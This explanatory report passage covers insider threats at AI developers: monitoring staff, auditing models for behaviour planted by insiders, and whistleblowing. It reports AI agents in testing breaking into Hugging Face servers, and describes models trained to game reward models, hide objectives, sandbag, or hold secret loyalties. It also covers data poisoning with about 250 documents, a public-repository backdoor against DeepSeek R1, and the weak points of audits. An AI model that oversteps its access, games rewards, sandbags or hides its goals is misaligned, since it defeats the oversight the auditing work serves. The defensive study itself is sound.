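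The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had recovered no files from the recorder's memory card. But in November prosecutors said they had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) quotes a filing that places these meetings throughout September. If the filing is right, recording began weeks before someone installed the device that the sweep found, so the sweep came late even though it succeeded.

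Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. The indictment of 27 October charges him with intercepting conversations, and does not allege espionage or theft of trade secrets. A judge refused bail on 19 October because Alfozan might flee. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the Saudi consulate had offered to pay the whole bond, whatever the amount. On 24 November the same judge granted release on a $1 million bond, saying there was "no spy story" in the case at that point.

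Prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, but they also said that his computer contained trade-secret material. The trial is set for 20 January, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, but the defence wants to postpone it.

### AI that reads staff records

A conventional detector can count the 100 files Dana opened but cannot determine why she opened them. A language model could read her work tickets and her team's calendar and find that she took over a colleague's project on Monday. This could help a lot, because false positives are the main weakness of monitoring and the records contain an ordinary explanation for most of them.

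Audit-LLM, which Chengyu Song and colleagues described in 2024, divides an investigation between several AI agents. One breaks it into smaller questions, another builds tools to search the logs for answers, and two more reach separate conclusions and then debate them. Song and colleagues tested the system partly on the CERT data, so their results have the same limits as those of earlier detectors. Models have become much more capable since then, but tests on this data are still limited by how realistic its simulated employees are.

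Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap describes a much broader AI search of development records, planned for January 2027. Bringing the records together should help with cases like Ding's, in which the relevant facts were scattered. It should also help investigators review a suspect's history, which Google failed to do on 8 December.

Because insiders are rare, most of the behaviour that a search flags will probably still be innocent. Running the same model twice does not provide two independent checks, because a model that misunderstands an unusual job once will probably misunderstand it again. A model may also accept a false explanation that an insider has written into a work ticket. An analyst should confirm any explanation with somebody who has no stake in it, such as the person who approved the work.

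A developer can partly measure how well its monitoring works by having authorised testers act as insiders and counting how often it detects them. Anthropic included simulated insider attacks in its 2024 plans. Measuring false positives is harder, because nobody can be certain that the other staff are innocent. A reasonable substitute is to have people review a random sample of alerts and record how many had an ordinary explanation.

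The central records also create a risk, because they would let an insider on the security team see who is working on what and who is already under suspicion. Access to them therefore needs two-person approval and a log that the security team cannot edit.

### What monitoring costs

Even with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent a year, an innocent employee who stays for ten years has about a 10 per cent chance of being investigated at least once, if the errors are random. They probably won't be, because people with odd hours, relatives abroad or unusual jobs will attract more of them.

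Nationality is a poor basis for deciding whom to monitor, even though Ding and Alfozan were both foreign nationals. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 staff come from a particular country and that 2 of the 5 insiders are among them. The share of insiders in that group would be four times the company's average, yet 498 of the 500 would be innocent, and a company that watched only that group would miss three insiders. The US government made this kind of mistake with its China Initiative, which the Biden administration ended in 2022. The Wire China notes that the initiative included a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin.

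Studies have found conflicting effects of monitoring on ordinary staff. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee found that theft fell and productivity rose at 392 American restaurants after managers installed software that flags suspicious transactions. In experiments and surveys that Chase Thiel and colleagues published in 2022, monitored people were more likely to break rules, apparently because they felt less responsible for their conduct. The restaurant software looked for a specific kind of theft in sales records, which may partly explain why it worked. Neither result applies easily to AI researchers, but together they support narrow monitoring with an obvious purpose.

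Monitoring may do the most harm at an AI developer by making staff less candid. Security programmes often treat resentment towards an employer as a warning sign. A model that searches messages for resentment will also flag people who think the company is neglecting safety, and who often say so openly. If they learn that criticism raises their score, they may stop writing it down or stop raising it at all. Colleagues may also become less willing to report what they have noticed. Such reports can matter, since an outside tip exposed Ding.

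Monitoring is easiest to justify for actions that could cause severe harm and that few people have an innocent reason to take, such as copying weights or sending hundreds of work files to a personal account. It is hardest to justify for private messages, mood and political opinions, which are intrusive to collect and only loosely related to the harm. A developer could watch its sensitive systems closely and let analysts read someone's messages only after they find a reason to in the access records and a second person agrees. It should also keep security records out of attendance checks and performance reviews, both for fairness and because, as Google's badge records suggest, people falsify records that can get them into trouble.

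## Examining a model for behaviour an insider planted

By the time a planted behaviour causes trouble, the insider responsible may have left the company and deleted their messages. Monitoring current staff would then reveal nothing, but the behaviour would still be in the weights and every copy of them. The developer therefore has the main piece of evidence, though it is difficult to interpret.

An engineer who finds a suspicious line in a program can usually work out what it does. A rule that recommends one company's products, for example, names the company and sits in a particular file. A model has no such line, because training adjusts billions of numbers slightly, many times over, and each number can affect answers on unrelated subjects. A learned preference for the company would be spread across many of these numbers, and none would look wrong by itself. Auditors have to examine the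 training data, the model's behaviour and the internal activity that produces its answers, and infer from these what the model learned.

### What an insider might plant

Sabotage tends to show up in ordinary performance tests. Banerjee and Aarne divide the remaining planted behaviours by how hard they are to find. A systematic bias, such as a slant towards one government, affects most answers on the subject, so evaluators can find it by asking many political questions. Agreeing on what a neutral answer would be is harder.

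A triggered behaviour, or backdoor, appears only in response to a particular phrase or situation. Researchers have demonstrated backdoors many times. Banerjee and Aarne describe a public case from 2025, in which a security researcher with no inside access, known as Pliny the Liberator, placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety rules.

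A secret loyalty in its fullest form would need no trigger. The model would look for opportunities to help a particular person or group, known as the principal, and adapt its methods to the situation. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time were not capable enough for this. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train narrower versions into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods could produce a broad secret loyalty.

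Testing may miss a narrow loyalty because nobody creates the situation that activates it. A broad loyalty has more opportunities to appear, but a capable model might also use its judgement about when to act on it.

The agenda's definition requires that someone caused the loyalty intentionally, and testing the model cannot establish this. In July 2025, for example, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that this was unintended and happened because the model had information about its own origins. An auditor who found the same pattern in another model would need the training records to find out whether anyone had planted it.

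### Searching the training data

Data poisoning means adding examples to training data to plant a behaviour. Before training, those examples are still separate documents that somebody could read and remove, so a developer might hope to find them by checking a sample.

An experiment with models of four sizes suggests that sampling would rarely work on the huge datasets used in pre-training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a simple behaviour, producing gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), while 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect.

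The 13-billion-parameter model learned from about 260 billion tokens, or fragments of words, and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. If the other documents were about as long, the dataset contained roughly 155 million documents, and about one in 620,000 was poisoned. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have this chance of seeing at least one:

1 − (1 − 1/620,000)^10,000 ≈ 1.6 per cent

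To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 250 planted documents, the reviewer would have to read about 1.9 million documents. At one a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, that would take more than 15 years. Banerjee and Aarne's example of a frontier dataset contains 100 trillion tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to plant the behaviour in a dataset of that size, but if they were, a sample of 10,000 documents would have about a 0.004 per cent chance of including one of them.

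Sampling is more promising for the much smaller deliveries of post-training data discussed in the section on peer review. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in post-training, although planting a behaviour more complicated than gibberish might take a different number.

Software can scan every document, but false positives become a problem, as they do in staff monitoring. Suppose a filter catches 99 per cent of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. In the dataset of 155 million documents, it would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 155,000 harmless ones. Provenance records could shorten that list a lot, because false alarms should come from many sources, whereas one insider's additions may share an account or a delivery date.

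In small experiments, Lamerton and Roger (2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*) found that testing models from the outside often missed narrow secret loyalties, while monitoring the dataset found poisoned samples. The research agenda warns against relying on dataset monitoring alone, because a model can also pick up traits from data that looks innocuous.

An insider might also tamper with the filter. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring more than one person to authorise changes to it, and regularly feeding it known bad samples that it should catch. If it misses them, the filter is not working properly, whether by accident or through tampering. They also suggest dividing the filtering between teams, so that an insider in one team does not know the whole system. They acknowledge that this slows work down and leaves only a few people who understand all of it.

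### Four teams and one hidden objective

The best-known test of whether people can find a planted aim is an experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. The model therefore favoured whatever it had learned would score well, even when this did not help the user. It did not reveal the objective when asked.

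Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts, and examined the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which break that activity down into features that people can often label, such as "computer code" or "flattery". According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

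This result is encouraging for a developer, which has its own models' weights and data. But only one team worked without them, so its result could reflect skill or luck rather than lack of access. The training data also included documents describing the flaws the model was supposed to exploit, so a good search could lead auditors almost directly to the answer. A real insider would have no reason to supply such a description. The teams also knew they were taking part in an audit, whereas a developer's staff would be checking one release after another, nearly all of them clean.

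### AI auditors and their detection rates

People cannot repeat this kind of game once they know the answer, so later researchers used AI agents, which can start each attempt without that knowledge. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internals. It solved the Marks game in 13 per cent of attempts. Its main weakness was fixating on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent.

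Four independent attempts, each with a 13 per cent chance of success, would succeed at least once about 43 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Anthropic pooled many agents, so the agents were probably repeating one another's mistakes, or the pooling step was discarding some right answers. The agent needed both the internals tools and the data search to succeed. In one run, an internal feature suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by chatting with the model. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so the results may overstate the agent's ability.

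A second Anthropic agent held hundreds of conversations at once to look for anything worrying, and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. A person then had to read the many transcripts it flagged.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and have learned not to admit to it. One behaviour is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any of them was right.

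With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best addition was a second AI model that wrote varied prompts for the target, which raised the rate to between 52 and 58 per cent depending on the type of prompt. Tools for inspecting a model's internals helped with some models but lowered the success rate with others. One such tool, which steers a model's internal activity towards honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3 per cent because the steered models often reported faults they did not have.

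*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) soon superseded that result, reporting a better version of the same kind of tool. On half of the AuditBench models, generally the easier half, the tool raised the auditor's success rate from between 42 and 44 per cent to between 83 and 91 per cent. The auditor in the original AuditBench tests was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and much more capable models are now available. The published rates are therefore better evidence about particular tools than about what a well-equipped audit could find today.

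The differences between target models may be more lasting. Averaged across all the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. The groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained the models. A developer does not know which group an insider's work would most resemble, so it should take little reassurance from a high score on one group.

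### When some of the models are innocent

Every AuditBench model has something to find, which makes the auditor's job easier than a developer's. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners included models that did not sandbag in a game about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). An insider might want a dangerous model to sandbag so that it looks safe enough to release. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed under certain conditions. The other three had harmless oddities, such as an excess of double negatives.

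A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which of the five models were sandbagging. It classified one model correctly, identifying one of the two that were sandbagging but missing the other and wrongly flagging the three that were not. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. The team then had a further 80 hours in which it could also retrain the models, and it classified two correctly.

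Retraining was the most useful method. Training on a single correct worked answer brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so improvement did not prove tampering. Taylor and colleagues recommend retraining to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it. A developer that follows this advice should keep a copy of the original model, because retraining may also remove evidence of what an insider did.

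Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models and one team of auditors are too few to establish an error rate. More routine checks may face a similar difficulty. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard tests of whether models behave as intended recently failed to distinguish production models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

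Passing an audit may be only weak evidence that a model is clean. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 100 contains a planted behaviour, and that an audit detects half of these but also flags 10 per cent of clean models. A flagged model then has about a 5 per cent chance of containing a planted behaviour. A model that passes has about a 0.6 per cent chance, compared with 1 per cent before the audit.

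A false positive does less harm here than in staff monitoring, because auditors can question a model for weeks without damaging an employee's career. A developer can therefore reasonably follow up weak suspicions, provided that it does not treat a flagged model as an accusation against whoever trained it.

### Data, behaviour and internals compared

| Where auditors look | What they need | Best suited to | Main weakness |
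|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A complete copy, with records of who added what | Finding the examples and tracing them to an account | Harmful examples can look ordinary, or be missing from the records |
| Behaviour | The ability to send prompts | Biases and habits that appear often | Rare triggers and situations that nobody thinks to test |
| Internals | The weights and specialist tools | Suggesting what to ask about | Noisy results that are hard to interpret |

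Researchers disagree about the value of testing behaviour alone. Banerjee and Aarne consider it inadequate and unlikely to reveal even basic backdoors, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor did best with tools that only sent prompts. They probably disagree because they expect to find different kinds of behaviour. Many AuditBench behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, but a model that misbehaves only after a particular phrase will pass any test that omits that phrase. Banerjee and Aarne's pessimism seems the safer assumption when an insider has planned carefully.

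The methods also work better together. On one group of models with a hidden scepticism towards AI regulation, the AuditBench auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone. It succeeded in 8 when a sparse autoencoder showed it features related to regulation and criticism of government, which gave it topics to ask about. With a tool that sent varied prompts, it succeeded in 15, so the clue did not have to come from the model's internals.

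Developers have a further advantage over outsiders because they keep earlier copies of the same model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after a round of training and identified the subject of that training much more accurately than by prompting. Training on a subject that nobody had approved would need an explanation.

Copies of the model saved during training can also help to identify who planted a behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to audit models throughout training instead of only at the end. Once auditors know what behaviour to look for, they can test a copy from the middle of the training period, then one from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 64 saved copies, six tests are enough to find the interval in which the behaviour appeared, because 2⁶ = 64. Investigators then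 need to examine only the data and settings that changed during that interval. This method requires a behaviour that appears reliably once learned, and it works less well if the behaviour developed gradually.

### When the suspect may have built the tests

The person best placed to test a model is often someone who helped to train it, and that person may be the insider. The head of an evaluation team, for example, might know the test questions, decide which copy of the model to test and write the summary that executives read. If they are under suspicion, an audit that relies on them for the questions, the copy or the summary could pass a model that it should have failed.

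An independent auditor should obtain the weights directly from the system that releases them and check that their hash matches that of the approved version. The training data and its records should come from storage that the suspected insider cannot edit. The auditor needs to choose the tests, keep some of them secret from the people who train the model, and report to somebody who does not work for the suspect. Colleagues cannot correct a bad test they have never seen, so the developer could disclose the tests after each audit and write new ones for the next.

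An insider could also tamper with the auditor's software. The research agenda cites an experiment in which 32 altered training examples were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a safety classifier, a model that screens for harmful content. The classifier's general performance changed too little for testers to notice. If the same insider could reach both a model and the tools that check it, a clean result from those tools would be very weak evidence that the model was sound. The agenda recommends that governments obtain evaluation tools from a different source than the systems being evaluated, and it would be sensible for developers to do the same.

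A developer could also have a competitor test its models. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own evaluations on the other's leading public models. An insider at one company would have had little influence over tests the other had written. But competitors are unlikely to give each other weights or training data, which the successful teams in the Marks experiment had.

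Outside evaluators who work inside the company could have that access. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, both companies committed in 2026 to hosting them, and Anthropic said that its evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. It will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the developer they assess. That seems right, because an evaluator who depends on the developer's goodwill has a reason not to pursue an awkward finding about a senior person.

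Evaluators with an employee's access could themselves steal weights or tamper with them, so two-person approval and logging should apply to them too.

A developer can measure how good its auditors are by giving them several copies of a model, some clean and some with a behaviour that colleagues have planted for the exercise. Taylor and colleagues used a referee to enforce the rules and judge the answers, and counted flagging a clean model as a failure. The referee should come from outside both the training team and the audit team, and the developer must keep the altered copies well separated from the release system.

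## Reports from colleagues, and how they differ from leaks

Investigators need a reason to audit a model or search somebody's logs. In other industries, that reason is usually a report from someone who noticed something odd.

### How fraud at work comes to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, has studied its members' cases for 30 years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers. Tips exposed 43 per cent of them, internal audit 15 per cent and management review 13 per cent. Employees gave 55 per cent of the tips, so they exposed roughly 24 per cent of all frauds (0.43 × 0.55). About a third of tips came from outsiders such as customers and vendors, which is a good reason to open a reporting channel to them too. An outside tip also exposed the contractors who misused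 Anthropic's models.

Tips tend to come late. Frauds that a tip exposed had typically lasted 12 months, the same as frauds overall, while those that surveillance or monitoring exposed had lasted about 6 months. Frauds by ordinary employees typically lasted 8 months before detection, those by managers 14, and those by owners and executives 23.

The typical fraud lasted 11 months and cost $100,000 at organisations with a hotline or another formal reporting channel, compared with 17 months and $150,000 at organisations without one. The channel may not explain the whole difference, because a company that sets up a hotline probably also has better auditors.

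These figures describe only fraud that somebody caught. ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2026) covers the largest case each examiner had recently finished investigating, provided the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. If such cases made up only half of all fraud, tips would have exposed about 22 per cent of the total. Fraud also tends to leave a gap in the accounts, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. So the survey is good evidence that people notice things that auditors miss, but it doesn't show how often a colleague at an AI developer would notice a planted behaviour.

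### Why colleagues stay silent

Colleagues may hesitate to report a friend because it could end the friend's career, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain. People also stay quiet because they doubt their suspicions, often with good reason. A developer will probably hear more if it invites questions, such as who approved a training run, than if it asks staff to accuse each other. Fear discourages reporting most when the suspect is senior, or when the witness depends on the employer for a visa or for shares they have not yet received.

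People also assume that someone else has already spoken up. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85 per cent of those who thought nobody else could hear went for help, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. If five real witnesses each acted independently with a 31 per cent chance of going for help, at least one would go about 84 per cent of the time (1 − 0.69⁵), no more often than a lone witness. The same could happen at an AI developer if a team saw a strange training run on a shared dashboard and everyone assumed that the manager knew about it.

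Even when colleagues report a concern, the person they tell may do nothing. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) is for people who guard nuclear material, but many of its lessons come from failures elsewhere. It cautions organisations against assuming that anyone will read warning signs correctly. One of its cases is Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who shot 13 people dead at the Fort Hood army base in Texas in November 2009.

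Hasan had hidden little. During his training in Washington, he alarmed classmates with presentations that seemed to defend violent extremism. A Senate inquiry later found that an instructor and a colleague had each called him a "ticking time bomb". Yet his written evaluations were favourable and described his interest in extremism as useful research. His superiors had reasons to promote him and let him move on, because the army was short of psychiatrists and a critical evaluation might have led to a dispute.

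Meanwhile, FBI agents in San Diego had noticed Hasan's messages to a radical preacher they were investigating, and asked a task force in Washington to look into him. An investigator there read the favourable evaluations and dropped the matter without interviewing Hasan or anyone who worked with him. The FBI and Hasan's colleagues each had part of the evidence, and interviewing one classmate might have brought it together.

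An investigator at an AI developer could make the same mistake by relying on a researcher's performance reviews. Reviewers have to keep working with the researcher, so they may leave out what the team told them. The investigator would do better to ask the team directly what the researcher did, when, and who else saw it. These questions also keep the inquiry focused on conduct rather than religion or nationality.

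### A reporting channel, step by step

Suppose that Erin, who tests models, notices that her team leader replaced a file of safety results the night before a board meeting. A working channel would handle her report like this:

1. **Intake.** Erin reports to somebody outside her team leader's chain of command. In the ACFE cases, people who did not use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor, which would be useless here. The system sends her report to two recipients in different departments, so neither can quietly lose it.
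2. **Acknowledgement.** Erin gets a receipt and a case number within days. If she reported anonymously, she can use the number to answer follow-up questions without giving her name.
3. **Protection.** Only the people handling the case learn who she is. If just three people could have seen the file, leaving out her name will not hide her, so investigators might announce a routine check of several teams' results instead. For the next year, someone outside her department reviews any plan to dismiss, demote or transfer her.
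4. **Investigation.** A person with no stake in the result secures the logs and both versions of the file before asking the team leader for an explanation.
5. **Feedback.** Erin learns when the investigation ends and, as far as privacy allows, what it found. Otherwise she cannot tell whether anyone looked into her report, and she may take it elsewhere.
6. **Escalation.** The report goes to an independent director if it concerns a senior person or if investigators miss a deadline. Erin also knows which regulators she may approach without asking the company's permission.

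Mondaq's *ACFE 2026 Report* argues that a hotline works only if staff trust the company to take reports seriously and protect the people who make them. A year without any reports may therefore be a sign that staff lack that trust.

A company can also answer a report without dealing with the problem, as seems to have happened when two OpenAI employees emailed executives about poor monitoring. Months later, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 Democratic members of Congress raised these warnings. According to the letter, which relies on reporting by the New York Times, executives had replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. These executives were responsible for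 the schedule that the warning threatened. Step 6 would have given the two employees a way to reach directors who weren't responsible for it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

People who have left a company no longer have a manager to fear, so they should be among the most useful sources of information about it. But until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign although he had nearly $2 million at stake, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

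OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms in May 2024. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Even if that is true, the threat alone could have kept people quiet. OpenAI later released former staff from the promise, and CapEdge reports that Altman announced the company was removing the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions on cancelling equity.

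The agreements may also have discouraged reports to the authorities. In July 2024, the press reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Senators then asked Altman whether employee agreements had stopped staff from telling regulators about risks, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

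In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked developers to drop agreements that bar criticism of the company over risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked for protection for people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

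OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. In its Responsible Scaling Policy the same month, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy to the officer responsible for it, and a route to board members for reports about that officer. The route to the board matters because staff may need to report the person who runs the reporting channel.

A route to the board is of little use if employees expect punishment for using it. In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers over alleged leaks, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says that OpenAI reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about weak security and later told him he would not have been fired if he had not sent it. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises his account that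 the document he allegedly leaked contained nothing confidential. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that an employer has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that these laws did not help the signatories of the 2024 letter, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

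California addressed part of this gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law bars frontier developers from punishing certain staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. These staff may report to a manager, the state attorney general or a federal authority. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also have an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors who are not accused in them. If an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to their dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

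These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Erin would probably qualify because she tests models, but an engineer who noticed the same file while repairing a server might not.

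SB 53 also covers many concealed projects poorly. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it concerns dangers from the developer's own activities. A colleague's theft of research would not clearly count. A more general California law protects employees who report suspected crimes and may cover some of these cases.

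The European Union's rules cover more people, including contractors and former staff. Its whistleblower directive requires organisations with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If the employer then punishes whoever made the report, it must prove it had another reason. From August 2026, the AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the Act, and the European Commission's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports since November 2025. But most staff at the leading American developers work outside the EU.

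The United States has no comparable federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It fits concealed projects better than SB 53 because it would cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology.

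### When a report becomes a leak

Someone who reports a concern takes it to a person with the authority or duty to act on it, while someone who leaks gives confidential information to a person with no right to it. The distinction can't depend on whether the company gave permission, since a company under investigation would rarely allow staff to talk to the regulator. The amount disclosed matters too. For example, Erin doesn't have to hand over the model's design to tell a regulator that her team leader replaced some results.

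Publication falls between a report and a leak. The EU directive protects people who go public if they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent danger, or if the proper channels failed to act in time. SB 53 gives no such protection, and its list of recipients leaves out journalists and private safety organisations.

Developers increasingly ask private safety organisations to examine their work, so employees may have to share sensitive information with outsiders as part of their job. Without precise rules, a company and its employee can disagree in good faith about whether a message was allowed.

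### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang centres on a disagreement over such contacts. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let the evaluator METR examine some of its records. Korbak was the main technical contact. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Balesni was separately campaigning for developers to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning from people.

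On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, reports that security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

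| Question | The researchers | OpenAI | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the outside contact part of their work? | Korbak says talking to METR was his job; Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt | They broke clear policies on sensitive information | The policies, and what managers had approved |
| What did they share? | Nothing confidential; Balesni removed sensitive details first | They mishandled sensitive information | Which information, and who received it |
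| Why use Signal? | Disappearing messages are normal security practice | Signal was not an approved channel, but was not the only reason | Whether OpenAI enforced this rule on others |
| Why was Wang in an executive's inbox? | She had old access from recruiting work, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email by mistake | The access itself was not the problem | What she did that broke the rules |

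KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused the three researchers of breaking its policies more than once and said the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company later called it a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Korbak says he received no details and nothing in writing. All three suspect that OpenAI dismissed them for their safety work, which the company denies.

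Outsiders can partly check whether the researchers had a hidden aim. Balesni posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, and says he discussed his own version with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak had publicly criticised the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes a September post in which he said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. On this evidence, their campaign was dissent rather than a concealed project.

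Open dissent doesn't rule out a secret leak, however. A person can argue for a policy in front of the chief scientist and also send confidential material to an ally. The disappearing messages are only weak evidence of a leak. Suppose an investigator thought, before checking any phones, that a researcher had a 10 per cent chance of being a leaker. If 90 per cent of leakers and 45 per cent of innocent researchers used disappearing messages, finding them would raise that chance to only about 18 per cent. These figures are invented, but if Korbak is right that the practice is common in Silicon Valley, the real increase would also be modest. The messages would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had told staff to keep all contact with METR on a system that preserves records.

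Neither side's general reputation can establish who is right. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of how OpenAI had treated earlier critics. That history is a fair reason to ask OpenAI for evidence, but it cannot show what was in these messages. OpenAI may also have legal reasons not to discuss former employees, so its silence doesn't prove that it has no case.

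An independent reviewer could resolve much of this without publishing any secrets. They would need the written rules in force at the time, the messages that allegedly broke them, and any approvals from managers. It would also help to know how OpenAI had treated other employees who used Signal or kept access they no longer needed. If it had ignored the same conduct in people who did not criticise the company, the researchers' account would be much more plausible. The members of Congress asked some of these questions in their letter of 29 October, including what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal.

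SB 53 would probably help the researchers only a little. As safety staff, they may well have counted as covered employees, and the law could protect warnings they gave their managers about catastrophic risks. It would not protect messages to METR or Greenblatt, because neither is on its list of recipients.

Whoever is right, other staff are affected. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. In their open letter, the three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

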